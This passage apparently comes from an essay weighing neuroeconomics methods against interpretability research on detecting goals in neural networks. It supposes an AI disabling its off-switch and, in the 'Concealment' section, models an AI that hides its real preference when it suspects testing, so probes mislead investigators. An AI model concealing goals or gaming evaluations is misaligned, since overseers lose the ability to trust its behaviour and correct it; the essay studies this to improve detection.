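This makes finding goals in networks harder than finding value in brains, but choice theory doesn't solve the problem, because it explains how to rank options once somebody has listed them. Investigators also need ways to discover candidates. Olds's experiments on rats showed that an experiment can reveal a reward nobody expected. Researchers who study objectives in networks hope to work backwards from the network instead. They give the example of an AI trying to disable its off-switch, which would need to represent where the switch is and what protects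 it. If investigators found this information in the part of the network that selects actions, they might infer the goal without having guessed it beforehand.

### Fixed anatomy and shifting personas

Midbrain dopamine neurons occupy the same small area in every monkey, so researchers can return to them, compare animals and check another laboratory's results. Networks have no comparable anatomy: concepts usually spread across many units, and models with the same design but different training may arrange them differently. A probe could read preferences in both Gemma and Qwen, but steering along the preference direction changed choices only in Gemma.

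A paragraph of instructions could also reverse some of Gemma's apparent preferences. A monkey's preferences change too, for example when it has drunk enough, but it is still the same monkey, and the experimenter can follow the change. With a language model, an investigator must decide whether a signal belongs to the model, to the persona it is playing, or to the text it is describing. Theory seems more useful for language models than it was for the brain, because investigators have to identify a signal by what it does and can't rely on its location.

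### Complete access

Researchers can also access all of a network's activations, which they cannot do with a brain. A commenter on Wentworth's essay who works in computational biology raised a similar point against his comparison. The commenter argued that biologists have noisy data and single snapshots of cells, so they need better measurements, whereas researchers studying networks can see every parameter and may only need better mathematics. Another commenter expected large AI models to help explain networks soon.

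Complete access to a network reduces the need for theory, because researchers can test and discard poor guesses quickly. They could try thousands of candidate directions, steer the network along each and see which ones change its choices. But testing more candidates also produces more coincidences, as it does with the thousands of voxels in a brain scan. Llama 3 70B has 655,360 activations for a single token, so hundreds could appear to follow value by chance. Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their microprocessor and learned little about how it processed information. Access helps most when researchers follow up a correlation with an intervention and a suitable control.

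### Concealment

A monkey in a juice experiment drinks whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to take the juice it likes less. Physiologists could therefore trust its choices as a measure of value and look for neurons whose activity matched them. An AI system that recognized a test might instead choose whatever its developers would approve of.

Suppose that a system values one outcome, X, at 10 when nobody is watching, but at −2 if its developers see the choice and retrain it. It values an approved outcome, Y, at 1 in either case. If it believes that it is being tested with probability p, then choosing X is worth

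10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p,

which is greater than 1 only if p is below 0.75. A system that is 90% sure of being tested would choose Y every time. An investigator would fit a higher utility to Y, train a probe on those utilities and find activity that predicted the choices, without learning anything about X.

Therefore, if a network conceals its goals, evidence from inside it becomes more important, but the method neuroeconomists used to interpret such evidence becomes less reliable. Economists can partly prevent people and monkeys from misrepresenting their preferences. In the auction that Hill and colleagues used, a bidder gains nothing by misrepresenting what the juice is worth. But this works only because the experimenters know that the bidder wants juice. To design a similar test for a network, researchers would first have to know what could serve as a reward for it.
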